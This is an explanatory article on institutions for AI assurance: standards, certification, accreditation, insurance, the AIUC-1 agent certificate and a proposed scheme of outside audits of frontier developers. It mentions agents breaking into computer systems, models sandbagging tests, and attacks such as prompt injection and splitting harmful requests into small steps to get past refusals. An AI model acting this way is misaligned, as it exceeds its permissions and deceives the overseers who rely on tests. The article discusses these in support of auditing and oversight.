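# Supporting institutions for safe AI: certification, auditing, safety firms, insurance and trained professionals

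## What these institutions are and why they are proposed

Supporting institutions for safe AI are organisations, outside legislatures and courts, that check whether AI systems and their developers are as safe as claimed, or that put a price on the risk. Some write standards, some test, audit or certify, some sell insurance, and all of them need trained people. The checking is collectively called assurance, which means measuring and communicating whether a system or developer is as trustworthy as claimed. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimated the British assurance market at more than 524 companies and about £1.01 billion of value added in 2024, although independent outside firms made up a fairly small part of it. Advocates of these institutions think that governments cannot write good technical rules for AI fast enough on their own. Critics fear that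 private checkers will end up serving the companies they check.

### A hospital and a safety claim

Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to summarise patient records for ward staff. The seller promises that the agent almost never invents facts, but the hospital has no good way to check this. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* points out that most organisations buy AI rather than build it, so they are in the same position.

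Something close to this happened in Texas. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarised patients' condition and treatment, and at least four major hospitals were sending it patient data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General. Healthcare Dive reported that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same limit. A hallucination is a false or misleading output. In September 2024 the attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement, saying that the figures were likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing. The agreement was not a financial settlement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, and it left the true error rate in dispute.

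For a hospital to check for itself, with 95% confidence, that severe errors occur less often than once in 100,000 summaries, its clinicians would have to read about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. Someone would first have to decide what counts as "severe".

Each institution does part of this work. A standard-setter defines what counts as a severe error and how to count it. An evaluator tests what the model can do or tends to do. An auditor compares the developer's claims, systems and practices with stated criteria, and so would also ask how the company arrived at its advertised rate. A certifier formally states that a product, organisation or person meets a standard. An accreditor examines the certifier and confirms that it is competent and impartial. An insurer takes on part of the possible loss in return for a premium, which gives it a reason to charge careless customers more.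 A trained professional, whose skills a recognised body has vouched for, does the testing or auditing.

Separate organisations usually do these jobs. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards but does not issue certificates. Outside certification bodies issue them, and may do so without being accredited.

In practice, the chain is incomplete. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and an industry group, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), published voluntary guidance in 2025, which they describe as an "initial, high-level document". In June 2026, the Joint Commission added a certificate for hospitals that can show sound data management, bias reduction, safety monitoring and staff training, according to Olsen (2026), in *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*. The programme does not validate individual AI products, according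 to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, so a certified hospital would still have no independent check on a vendor's promise of one error in 100,000.

### Why careful developers go unrewarded

Economists call the hospital's difficulty an information asymmetry, meaning the seller knows something about the product that the buyer does not. George Akerlof showed in 1970 that this can ruin a market, a point that *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) restates. In the standard example, the owner of a good used car would gladly reveal its condition, but the buyer cannot take the owner's word, so the car may go unsold.

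The same thing could happen with AI agents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a buyer would pay 100 for a safe agent and 20 for an unsafe one, and that an agent costs a careful developer 70 to make and a careless one 10. If half the developers are careful and buyers cannot tell which, a buyer will offer the average value, 60. Careful developers lose money at that price and leave. Buyers then realise that only unsafe agents remain, and the price drops to 20. In this example, careful developers can stay only if they make up at least 62.5% of the market at the start.

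The example can be extended with a certifier that charges 5 and passes every careful developer's agent. If it passes no careless developers, a certified agent sells for 100 and being careful is profitable. If it passes some, buyers who know this will pay less for a certified agent. Certification still helps careful developers when a moderate share of careless ones pass. Once more than about 45% of them pass, however, a certified agent sells for less than the 75 that a careful developer now has to recover, and certification is only an extra cost.

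Experimental work on AI supports the same conclusion. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes a simulated market of good and bad AI systems in which researchers varied how much participants could learn about them. They concluded that even a simple badge can reduce harmful adoption, provided that "low accuracy" labels reliably identify the bad systems. That condition is hard to meet for some kinds of failure. The study concerned accuracy, which outsiders can measure with ordinary tests, but a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses is hard to detect even after years of ownership.

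Even a fully informed buyer may choose the cheaper, riskier product if other people carry the risk. Patients bear the harm from a bad summary, and the general public would bear the harm from an AI system that helped someone attack a power grid. Insurance can help where the law makes the company liable, because the company then pays now, through its premium, for the risk of later harm. techUK reported in June 2026 that insurers were already taking assurance practices into account in their coverage decisions. For catastrophic risks, though, a commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that insurers cannot yet do this, because they have no trusted outside assessment to work from.

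Buyers of assurance also have trouble judging what they are buying. The UK government found that the quality of the services on sale was unclear. It also found that none of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. A hospital may therefore be unable to tell whether the auditor it hires to check an AI agent is competent.

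### Command, self-regulation and the ground between

An older approach to dangerous products is regulation by command, often called command-and-control, in which government writes a specific rule, checks for breaches and punishes them. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) cites Canada's safety rules for toys. A soft toy fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, ignites within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. The rule is specific enough that a manufacturer knows exactly what to test.

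Under self-regulation, companies set their own rules and check themselves. Much early AI governance took this form or a related one, soft law, which consists of published expectations that no government can directly enforce. Hadfield and Clark cite a count of 634 soft-law programmes for AI as of 2019, about 95% of them published in the preceding five years. Most are abstract, and they converge on ideas such as transparency and fairness.

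Several arrangements lie in between. In performance-based regulation, the government sets the required result and the company chooses the method. In management-based regulation, or enforced self-regulation, the company must assess its own risks and write a plan for handling them, which a public authority or a private certifier may have to approve. Meta-regulation also obliges both sides to revise the requirements as they learn. For the hospital's agent, a command would specify the test and the permitted error rate. A performance rule might require that the summaries mislead staff no more often than those written by clinicians. A management-based rule would require the developer to have a working process for finding and reducing errors, without setting a maximum error rate. Hadfield and Clark classify nearly all Western AI regulation as management-based, including most of the European Union's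 AI Act.

### The technical and democratic deficits

Gillian Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, argue that governments cannot simply write commands for AI because of what they call the technical deficit: governments have not translated their aims into technical requirements that a developer could build to. A legislature can demand that an AI system be "fair", but statisticians have many measures of fairness, and no system can satisfy all of them at once. In Hadfield and Clark's account, officials lack expertise, but the larger problem is that nobody has yet invented many of the methods for predicting and constraining what complex AI systems do. AI regulators have little like the centuries of statistics and trial design that drug regulators can draw on.

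The Chinese case suggests that governments are more capable than this implies. China's national standards body turned a 2023 regulation on generative AI into concrete tests. Developers must keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that this was fast and precise, and add that its effect on the quality and cost of the systems is unknown. Refusal rates are also among the easier things to measure, and measuring them would do little to detect subtle mistakes, such as an agent's error in a patient's record.

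Western governments have mostly hoped that private standards bodies would supply the missing detail. Hadfield and Clark think the hope is false, partly because the standards produced so far describe procedures. ISO/IEC 42001, ISO's standard for how an organisation manages AI, leaves the technical detail to the business itself. Their deeper objection is the democratic deficit: handing political choices to private actors whom voters cannot hold to account. When the Franklin Institute, a private body, wrote safety standards for steam boilers in 1836, it hardly needed a mandate, because everyone agreed that riverboats should not explode. People do not agree in the same way on what counts as discrimination in hiring, or on how much risk to accept in exchange for faster medical progress. Yet the engineers on ISO's committees mostly work for companies that will adopt the standards. The public cannot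 even read the results for free. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards available in summer 2022, under a licence that forbade sharing them. (In 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled that standards serving as proof of compliance with EU law must be freely available.)

Giving government more of the decisions worsens the shortage of technical skill, while giving industry more of them worsens the shortage of legitimacy. To address both shortages, Hadfield and Clark propose regulatory markets, in which government sets the outcomes and licenses private regulators, and companies must buy oversight from one of these regulators. One of the proposal's two authors works for a company that such a scheme would govern, which is a reason to examine it closely, though the diagnosis of the two shortages can be judged separately.

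Others doubt that a private layer would serve the public at all. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026), Miranda Bogen and two colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, warn that a badly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Their example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A company can point to a completed audit while job applicants are no better off. The danger grows if a law also grants a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for certified companies, because people harmed by a product may then find it harder to sue.

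The group wants outside checks on AI. Its companion overview, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), accepts that outsiders can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise, but stresses that it is still hard to build a test that measures what the assessor wants to measure. Like Hadfield and Clark, the group distrusts checks whose content the industry decides. It differs from them over how readily government can keep private checkers honest.

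### Substitute, complement and preparation

Much of the argument about these institutions is about their relation to law, and people who favour the same institution often have different relations in mind.

A private institution substitutes for law when it does work that legislation might have done but has not. The Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification is an example. In *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*, Hughes (2026) reported in August 2026 that the New Jersey health system had become the first to earn it, and described private consortiums trying to set guardrails while federal regulation lags.

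A private body complements the law when the law creates a duty and the private body supplies the details or checks compliance. In American aviation, for example, makers of aircraft software can show that they meet the federal regulator's safety rules by following DO-178C, a detailed standard from a private non-profit association. Similarly, a company that follows the official European standards is legally presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act.

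Preparation means training the people and building the methods and organisations that a later law would need. The UK government judged that setting up a regulated industry body for AI assurance immediately "may be premature", and chose to begin with a code of ethics and a description of the skills required. The think tank interface has urged the EU and its member states to fund outside assessors now, so that there are enough of them as demand grows. The risk of preparing is that the law is never passed. The British roadmap presents the work mainly as a way to increase AI adoption and expand the assurance market.

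The consequences for a company that ignores an institution help show which role the institution plays. If it is a substitute, the company goes without a credential and may lose some customers. If it is a complement, the company breaks the law or gives up a legal advantage. If it is preparation, nothing happens to the company yet. An institution can change roles without changing its methods. For example, if a federal agency made the Joint Commission's hospital certificate a condition of payment, the assessors could keep asking the same questions, but a hospital that failed would lose income.

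## How standards, certification and accreditation work

The company that wants to sell its record-summarising agent to hospitals would probably start with ISO/IEC 42001. This is a management-system standard, which means it covers how an organisation runs its processes. Any organisation that makes or uses AI can seek certification against it.

### From committee draft to certificate

ISO develops computing standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a similar body for electrical technology. National standards bodies send experts to a joint AI committee, which circulates drafts and collects comments. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. The committee published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, as Anda Bologa describes in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis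 (CEPA). To meet the standard, a company must name who is responsible for its AI, assess the risks, keep records of its decisions, watch how its systems perform and act when something goes wrong.

The company first decides what the certificate will cover. It might include the team that builds the summarising agent and leave out a billing chatbot. It then assesses how the agent could harm people and works through 38 controls in an annex to the standard, recording which ones it applies and why it omits the rest. To deal with severe errors in summaries, for example, the company might have clinicians read 1,000 summaries a month, send the results to a named manager and investigate whenever more than five contain a severe error. The company sets these numbers itself. It must also carry out an internal audit and have its senior managers review the results before the outside auditors arrive.

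It then hires a certification body, which audits in two stages. The auditors first read the documents and judge whether the company is ready. They then interview staff and sample records to check whether people do what the documents describe. They might pick three months, ask for the clinicians' findings for those months and check that somebody investigated when the count went above five. They would not normally read the summaries. A serious failing blocks the certificate until the company corrects it, and someone outside the audit team makes the final decision.

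The certificate lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which samples part of the system, and they audit the whole system again before the certificate expires. If the clinicians stop reading summaries, the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

### Who checks the certifier

UKAS, the British accreditor, judges certifiers against ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for their competence, impartiality and consistency. One of its rules bars certifiers from advising a client on a management system they will later certify. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems (ISO/IEC, 2025).

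UKAS assessors read a certifier's paperwork and also watch its auditors at work, which accreditors call a witnessed assessment. In September 2025 UKAS reported that it was carrying out these assessments in the UK, the United States, China and India. Seven certification bodies were then close to finishing the process and 12 more had applied.

BSI, the British Standards Institution, was the first body to gain UKAS accreditation for certifying AI management systems. BSI (2025) announced the accreditation on 17 November 2025, though Bologa dates it to January 2026, and UKAS's own notice was circulating by late that month. BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) calls it the world's first accreditation of this kind, but BSI claimed only to be the first under UKAS, and it announced a Dutch accreditation at the same time. LRQA has since gained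 the same UKAS accreditation, as has ISOQAR, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026). In March 2026 BSI (2026) added a third accreditation, from the North American body ANAB.

Companies could buy ISO/IEC 42001 certificates 19 months before ISO and IEC published the requirements for the people auditing them. Anthropic, for example, announced its certificate in January 2025. Certifiers could already be accredited under the general rulebook, but that rulebook doesn't cover what an auditor should know about AI. BSI's press release, reposted as *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*, refers to a possible "wild west" of unaccredited providers. BSI profits from that worry, but a buyer can easily address it by asking who accredited the certifier.

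### What the certificate leaves open

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate and no test that a model must pass. If the agent made a severe error in three of every thousand summaries, 300 times the limit Pieces Technologies advertised, the company could still be certified because it set its own limit at five per thousand and stayed within it. Bologa likewise says of the best-known certificate holders that certification does not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude.

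The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), by a working group that included Gillian Hadfield, observed that early drafts of AI management standards either deliberately left the meaning of "responsible" AI open or defined it in ways that might not match what governments and the public want. The drafts standardised how an organisation makes decisions but did not settle whether it should aim for safety, efficiency or profit. Like Hadfield and Clark, the group wanted governments to decide this.

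A process audit can still find problems that a test of the model would miss. A model may perform well in a test even though nobody at the company is responsible for it, staff do not log complaints and engineers release updates without review. A hospital would want to know about these problems. But the certificate is not evidence about the agent's error rate. It may also cover only part of a company's AI operations, as Bologa reports is the case for AWS, Google and Microsoft.

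An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not show compliance with European law. In July 2026 the European standards bodies published their first standard written to support the AI Act, which covers quality management for providers of high-risk systems. It will carry the legal presumption of compliance once the European Commission formally recognises it. ISO/IEC 42001 overlaps with this standard but cannot replace it, so many companies will probably pay for both, and Bologa expects small vendors to struggle with the cost.

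The number of organisations that hold the certificate is hard to establish. Bologa lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the holders but gives no total, and the UKAS notices give only the number of certifiers in its programme, which was 19 by September 2025. That so many certifiers paid to enter suggests they expect customers, but it is weak evidence of how many AI developers have been audited and doesn't show whether careless developers are among them.

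### AIUC-1 and the testing of agents

AIUC-1 is an attempt to certify AI agents themselves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that also insures agents, launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six areas (security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society), according to security specialist Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

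AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, describes how AIUC and external auditors divide the work of certification. Auditors accredited by AIUC assess the controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests, repeats them at intervals, reviews all the material and issues the certificate. The submission gives the example of an agent that might pay out a refund without authority. The auditor checks the settings that restrict which tools the agent can use, the transaction limits and the logs of the agent's actions. In a separate test, AIUC tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data or make decisions outside its remit. Other tests check for harmful outputs and for hallucinations, which would concern the hospital most.

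*What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, describes four steps that usually take four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards, helps to close them, and tests the agent against hostile scenarios. Schellman or another auditor then examines the evidence and decides whether the company conforms. BSI also sells this audit, which covers governance, policies and operational controls. Certification is followed by "quarterly red-teaming and annual review", according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry non-profit that contributed to the standard. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

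Quarterly testing suits software that changes often. If a developer updates its agent at a random time, the next quarterly test is about six weeks away on average, while the next yearly audit is about six months away. Quarterly testing also involves more tests than a management-system audit would attempt. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI agents for auditors, describes thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents. Thousands of clean results would still be far fewer than the 300,000 that the hospital would need.

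In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) partnered with AIUC. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported that the two organisations presented their joint offering as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. It pairs AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, in which a licensed accountant reports on a company's controls over its information systems. American business customers routinely ask software suppliers for SOC 2 reports, but SOC 2 does not cover risks particular to agents, such as prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. The AICPA owns the SOC 2 criteria and is revising them. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reported the public consultation ten days after the joint offering appeared.

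| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Who does it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | A certification body, which may or may not be accredited | Full audit every three years, surveillance at least yearly |
| SOC 2 (Type 2) | Whether controls over an information system worked over a period of months | A licensed accounting firm | Usually yearly |
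| AIUC-1 controls audit | Operational, legal and technical controls around a particular agent | An auditor accredited by AIUC | Yearly |
| AIUC-1 technical tests | How the agent behaves under attack and in difficult cases | AIUC | At least quarterly |

A company can hold all of these at once, as Fieldguide does. In May 2026, Fieldguide called itself the first AI platform for audit and advisory work to earn AIUC-1, which suggests that the certificate was still rare.

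AIUC-1 comes closer than ISO/IEC 42001 to what the hospital wants to know, but its certification process is less independent. UKAS or a similar body can accredit an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, whereas AIUC accredits its own auditors. AIUC also helps clients close gaps before it tests them and issues the certificate, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not allow management-system certifiers to do. Avani Desai, the CEO of Schellman, argued in Fortune (2026) that an evaluator's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if it helped design the controls under review. Desai was writing about outside assessments of frontier developers, and praised the AICPA offering as a promising step, but the argument also applies to AIUC. Schellman assesses clients without advising them, but it does not run the technical tests.

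Bringing in the accountants helps with part of this, because licensed accountants must follow their profession's independence rules and can lose their licences for breaking them. But AIUC still does the testing and issues the certificate.

Certificates are also limited in scope. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit and with which tools and data. He advises buyers to ask which versions the audit covered and to request the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that a supplier's certificates do not show that a customer has set up a system safely. If the hospital connects a certified agent to its own records and gives it new permissions, AIUC may never have tested that configuration.

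The checks are also weakest for the most serious risks. According to Zeltser, companies can meet some of the safety and society controls with documentation alone. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists two controls against catastrophic harm, one on cyber-attacks and one on catastrophic misuse, and both call for the company to "implement or document" guardrails. A company might therefore face repeated tests of whether its agent invents refund policies, but only a document review of whether somebody could use the agent to attack a power grid.

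### How Underwriters Laboratories earned its mark

People who want a trusted mark for AI often point to UL, the mark of Underwriters Laboratories on American electrical goods. In 1893, the World's Fair in Chicago had a large display of electric lighting, and insurers feared the wiring would cause a fire. William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer from Boston, came to inspect it. The following year he opened the laboratory that became UL above a fire-patrol station in Chicago, with $350 worth of equipment and the backing of local insurance associations. Its first test, in March 1894, was of a non-combustible insulating material.

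The laboratory took the name Underwriters Laboratories in 1901 and published its first safety standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903. It soon added factory inspections, so that its label meant the goods leaving the factory still matched the tested sample. Manufacturers' fees gradually replaced the insurers' subsidies.

Manufacturers paid for the mark because they had trouble selling without it. Insurers could charge more for a building full of unapproved equipment, or refuse to cover it. Retailers did not want to stock goods that might start a fire in a customer's house. The mark began as a private venture, but public law then made it very hard to avoid. Cities adopted the National Electrical Code, first issued in 1897, and their inspectors looked for approved equipment. Federal workplace rules later required many kinds of electrical equipment to be approved by a recognised laboratory.

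The engineering problem was also easier to manage than the one AI poses. An electrical appliance can shock someone or start a fire, and engineers understood early on that this happens when insulation fails, a wire overheats or a part comes loose. They could test a cord by running too much current through it and measuring its temperature, and a cord that passed would behave in much the same way in every house. fathomai's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* contrasts this with AI assurance, which has to deal with probabilistic systems that developers keep updating and customers use in different settings. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told fathomai that she has to work out with the client what "good" means in every engagement. Shea Brown of the audit firm BABL AI called agents the hardest systems to test because they can meet so many different situations.

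UL's inspectors commonly visit a factory four times a year to check that the product has not changed since the laboratory tested it. AIUC retests an agent about as often, but it has to assume that the agent has changed since its last test.

The commercial pressure is weaker too, though it is growing. In 2024 the Schwartz Reisman Institute named limited demand as a main obstacle, since certifiers, auditors and companies will not invest until they see a return. By April 2026 Schellman reported that corporate buyers increasingly included AI governance in their checks on suppliers. But a corporate buyer worries mainly about its own losses. The insurers behind Merrill paid for fires regardless of who caused them, so they had reason to care about every faulty lamp in the city. AIUC's insurance business gives it a similar interest in the agents it covers, but not in other agents.

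### Whether certification changes behaviour

Certified firms often perform better than uncertified ones. Certification may have improved them, or better firms may be more likely to seek it. Either way, a certificate helps buyers find better suppliers. But if a government wants certification to make AI safer, it has to change what firms do.

ISO/IEC 42001 follows the general pattern of ISO 9001, an older standard for quality management whose effects have been studied. *ISO 9000 registration's impact on sales and profitability* (Heras, Dick and Casadesús, 2002) followed 400 certified and 400 uncertified Spanish companies over several years. The certified companies did better, but they had been ahead before certification and showed no sign of improving because of it. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared certified employers in California with similar uncertified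 ones, nearly 1,000 companies in all. The certified companies were much more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales and payrolls grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not. Matching companies accounts only for differences that researchers can measure, so some of these gains may have come from better management that was already in place before certification.

Studies of two environmental programmes give some idea of what outside audits add. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry set up after the Bhopal disaster and which at the time had no outside audits. Its members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies did. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* (Toffel, 2006) examined thousands of American factories to study ISO 14001, an environmental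 management standard that uses outside certifiers. Cleaner factories were more likely to adopt the standard, and adopters then improved more than similar factories that did not adopt it. The two programmes differ in other ways, but the contrast is what one would expect if audits keep out companies that want to join only for the reputation.

A certification with lax checks can be worse than none. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) compared websites carrying the TRUSTe privacy seal with independent safety ratings. About 5.4% of sites with the seal were rated untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. Dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe did little to keep them from getting the seal, much as a lax certifier would pass too many of the careless developers in the earlier example. A rival seal with somewhat stricter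 requirements did not have this problem.

Hospitals offer the closest parallel to safety-critical AI. Hospital accreditation is a form of certification, despite its name. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam and colleagues, 2018) used records of 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over at 4,400 American hospitals to compare hospitals accredited by private bodies, mostly the Joint Commission, with hospitals reviewed by state inspectors. Within 30 days of admission for common medical conditions, 10.2% of patients at accredited hospitals died, against 10.6% at the others, but the difference did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance. The death rate after surgery was 2.4% in both groups. Readmissions for medical conditions were slightly lower at accredited hospitals. The study shows that private checking did about as well as public checking,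 but it does not show how either compares with no checking.

Better organisations tend to volunteer for accreditation, and only a randomised trial deals properly with this problem. *The Impact of Accreditation on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Salmon and colleagues, 2003) reports one in 20 public hospitals in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, half of which entered an accreditation programme. Their average compliance with the programme's standards rose from 38% to 76%, while the other hospitals went from 37% to 38%. Of eight separate indicators of quality, however, only nurses' view of the care they gave clearly improved. The programme changed what hospitals did, but mostly in the things its assessors checked. The trial was small and may have ended before patients could benefit, so it does not prove that accreditation is useless, but it is a reason to doubt that a company with excellent AI paperwork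 has a safer model.

AIUC is well placed to find out whether its certificate improves agents, because it tests their behaviour as well as checking paperwork. It would have to run its technical tests both before and after helping a client close the gaps. In the process Schellman describes, the tests come only after the gaps are closed, so there is no baseline.

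## How an outside audit of a frontier developer works

The company that sells the hospital its record-summarising agent probably pays to use a model from a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A fault in that model can affect every product that relies on it, but a small vendor has little power to inspect its supplier.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors check a developer's safety and security claims, systems and practices using information that the company does not publish. The lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. The other 47 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess frontier models, and of AIUC. Some of the authors would therefore gain work from the proposal, although many are academics.

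Little auditing of this kind existed in late 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer. They usually tested a model once, under a confidential contract, and paid little attention to how the company made decisions.

### Why the auditors look at the whole company

An auditor could test a developer's public chatbot for a month, correctly find nothing wrong, and still learn little about the company. Brundage and colleagues call generalizing too far from such a finding an abstraction error, and they describe several ways it can happen.

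The developer has many systems besides its public chatbot, such as research models, previews for business partners and internal tools with wider permissions. Any of them could be more dangerous than the chatbot. The chatbot may also change the week after the audit, because an engineer gives it a new tool or loosens a filter. Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat might still carry it out when other software breaks it into many small steps. And protecting the public service doesn't help if thieves can copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, from a poorly protected research server. They could then run the model without any of the company's safeguards.

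The auditors examine the company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Training or running a large model takes many chips, so a developer that cannot account for a large share of its computing may have a system the auditors have not seen. On governance, the auditors ask questions such as who can delay a release and what happens to staff who raise concerns. The answers also help them decide how far to trust the documents they receive.

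Models that only the company's own staff use are included for similar reasons. A developer may keep its most dangerous system in-house, or remove safeguards for its researchers, and tests of public products would not reveal either. Events in 2026 strengthened the argument. *Suspicious Minds*, by Cullen O'Keefe (one of the 48 authors) and Winter (2026), recounts how OpenAI's internal agents broke into the computer systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An audit limited to products on sale would not have covered those agents.

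### Which risks the audit covers

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk:

- People may misuse a system on purpose, for example to attack computer networks or build weapons.
- A system may behave in ways nobody intended, through incompetence or because it pursues the wrong goal.
- Outsiders or employees may steal or tamper with models and data.
- Harm may grow out of the relationship between people and AI, as when a user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

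An invented diagnosis in a patient's record would count as unintended behaviour, and a leak of the records as a security failure.

This list was compared with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms. It covered every entry except those that did not involve frontier systems, such as accidents with self-driving cars, or did no very significant harm. The check is reasonable, but it cannot reveal risks that have not yet caused an incident. The list also leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, since these are hard to trace to one company's decisions.

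In some places, the list covers more than the law does. According to the paper, California's and New York's frontier AI laws do not cover harms from people's relationships with AI systems. An auditor who checked only legal duties in those states could ignore emotional dependence.

### The four assurance levels

What an audit can establish depends on what the auditors saw and how long they had. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell a three-week test from years of inspection. The level describes how much confidence a finding deserves, so a developer could in principle receive an AAL-3 report concluding that its safeguards are very poor.

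| Level | Duration | Rough cost | When feasible (forecast of January 2026) | Who should meet it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already | All frontier developers, as a minimum |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | The leading developers, as a near-term goal |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | Nobody yet, but leading developers should run pilots |
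| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | Nobody yet, with pilots to follow those for AAL-3 |

The paper describes the costs as very uncertain, and its dates for the two highest levels assume large investments soon. As an illustration, it suggests that a "leading" developer might be one that, within the past year, had produced a system no more than three months behind the best available.

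At AAL-1, the auditors send questions and tasks to the model much as a customer's software would. Unlike a customer, they can try several versions, switch off safety filters and read the model's written reasoning. They run private tests for dangerous abilities, spend some time attacking the system, review a limited set of documents and interview a few key people. They largely take the company's word for everything else. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditors could easily miss an ability that takes great skill to draw out, or a model that nobody mentioned. The paper describes METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models as one of the first audits at this level.

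At AAL-2, the auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They get partial access to the model's inner workings, samples of training and testing logs, records of the company's computing use, and its full safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough). They repeat some of the company's own tests to see whether staff ran them as described, and check that the model under audit is the one customers receive. They also look for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and interview staff from several departments to compare the written policy with what people do. The auditors could then conclude that the company followed its own rule for releasing a particular model. They still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

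Auditors largely drop that second assumption at AAL-3. They can examine every model, process and decision, and they watch major choices as the company makes them. Automated systems track how the company uses its chips. The lead auditor stays for years, somebody other than the company pays for the audit, and an oversight body reads the unredacted reports. The auditors might conclude that the company has carried out no secret training run above an agreed size, though they could be wrong if someone had compromised the monitoring equipment.

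AAL-4 is for readers who expect the company, or a government behind it, to cheat with great skill. It draws on the verification of arms-control treaties and is intended for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China. Several independent teams would inspect data centres at short notice, take sample chips apart to look for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Special hardware and cryptography would produce records that nobody could alter unnoticed. Cheating could still go undetected if it used a method the designers had not foreseen.

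For most buyers, the step from AAL-2 to AAL-3 matters most, because an audit at AAL-2 or below can catch carelessness but will probably not catch determined deception.

### From scoping to publication

In a hypothetical case at AAL-2, a developer claims that it releases a model only after the model passes 40 tests for unauthorised actions, and that its safety team can block a release.

An audit begins with a contract that sets out the claim being audited, the relevant risks, the standards to apply and each side's duties. The auditors choose their own measures, because a company that chose them could pick the ones it does well on. They should write down the tests and pass marks before they see any results, which makes it harder to explain away a bad score. They keep the right to widen the inquiry if they find something unexpected.

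Next, the two sides arrange access. The auditors might work in the developer's offices or on laptops that it monitors, so that its secrets do not leak. The auditors' tests must also stay secret, because a developer that saw them could train its next model to pass them. The developer promises not to view, keep or train on the tests without permission. The auditors can plant distinctive data in the tests so that they can later check whether a model has learned from them. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

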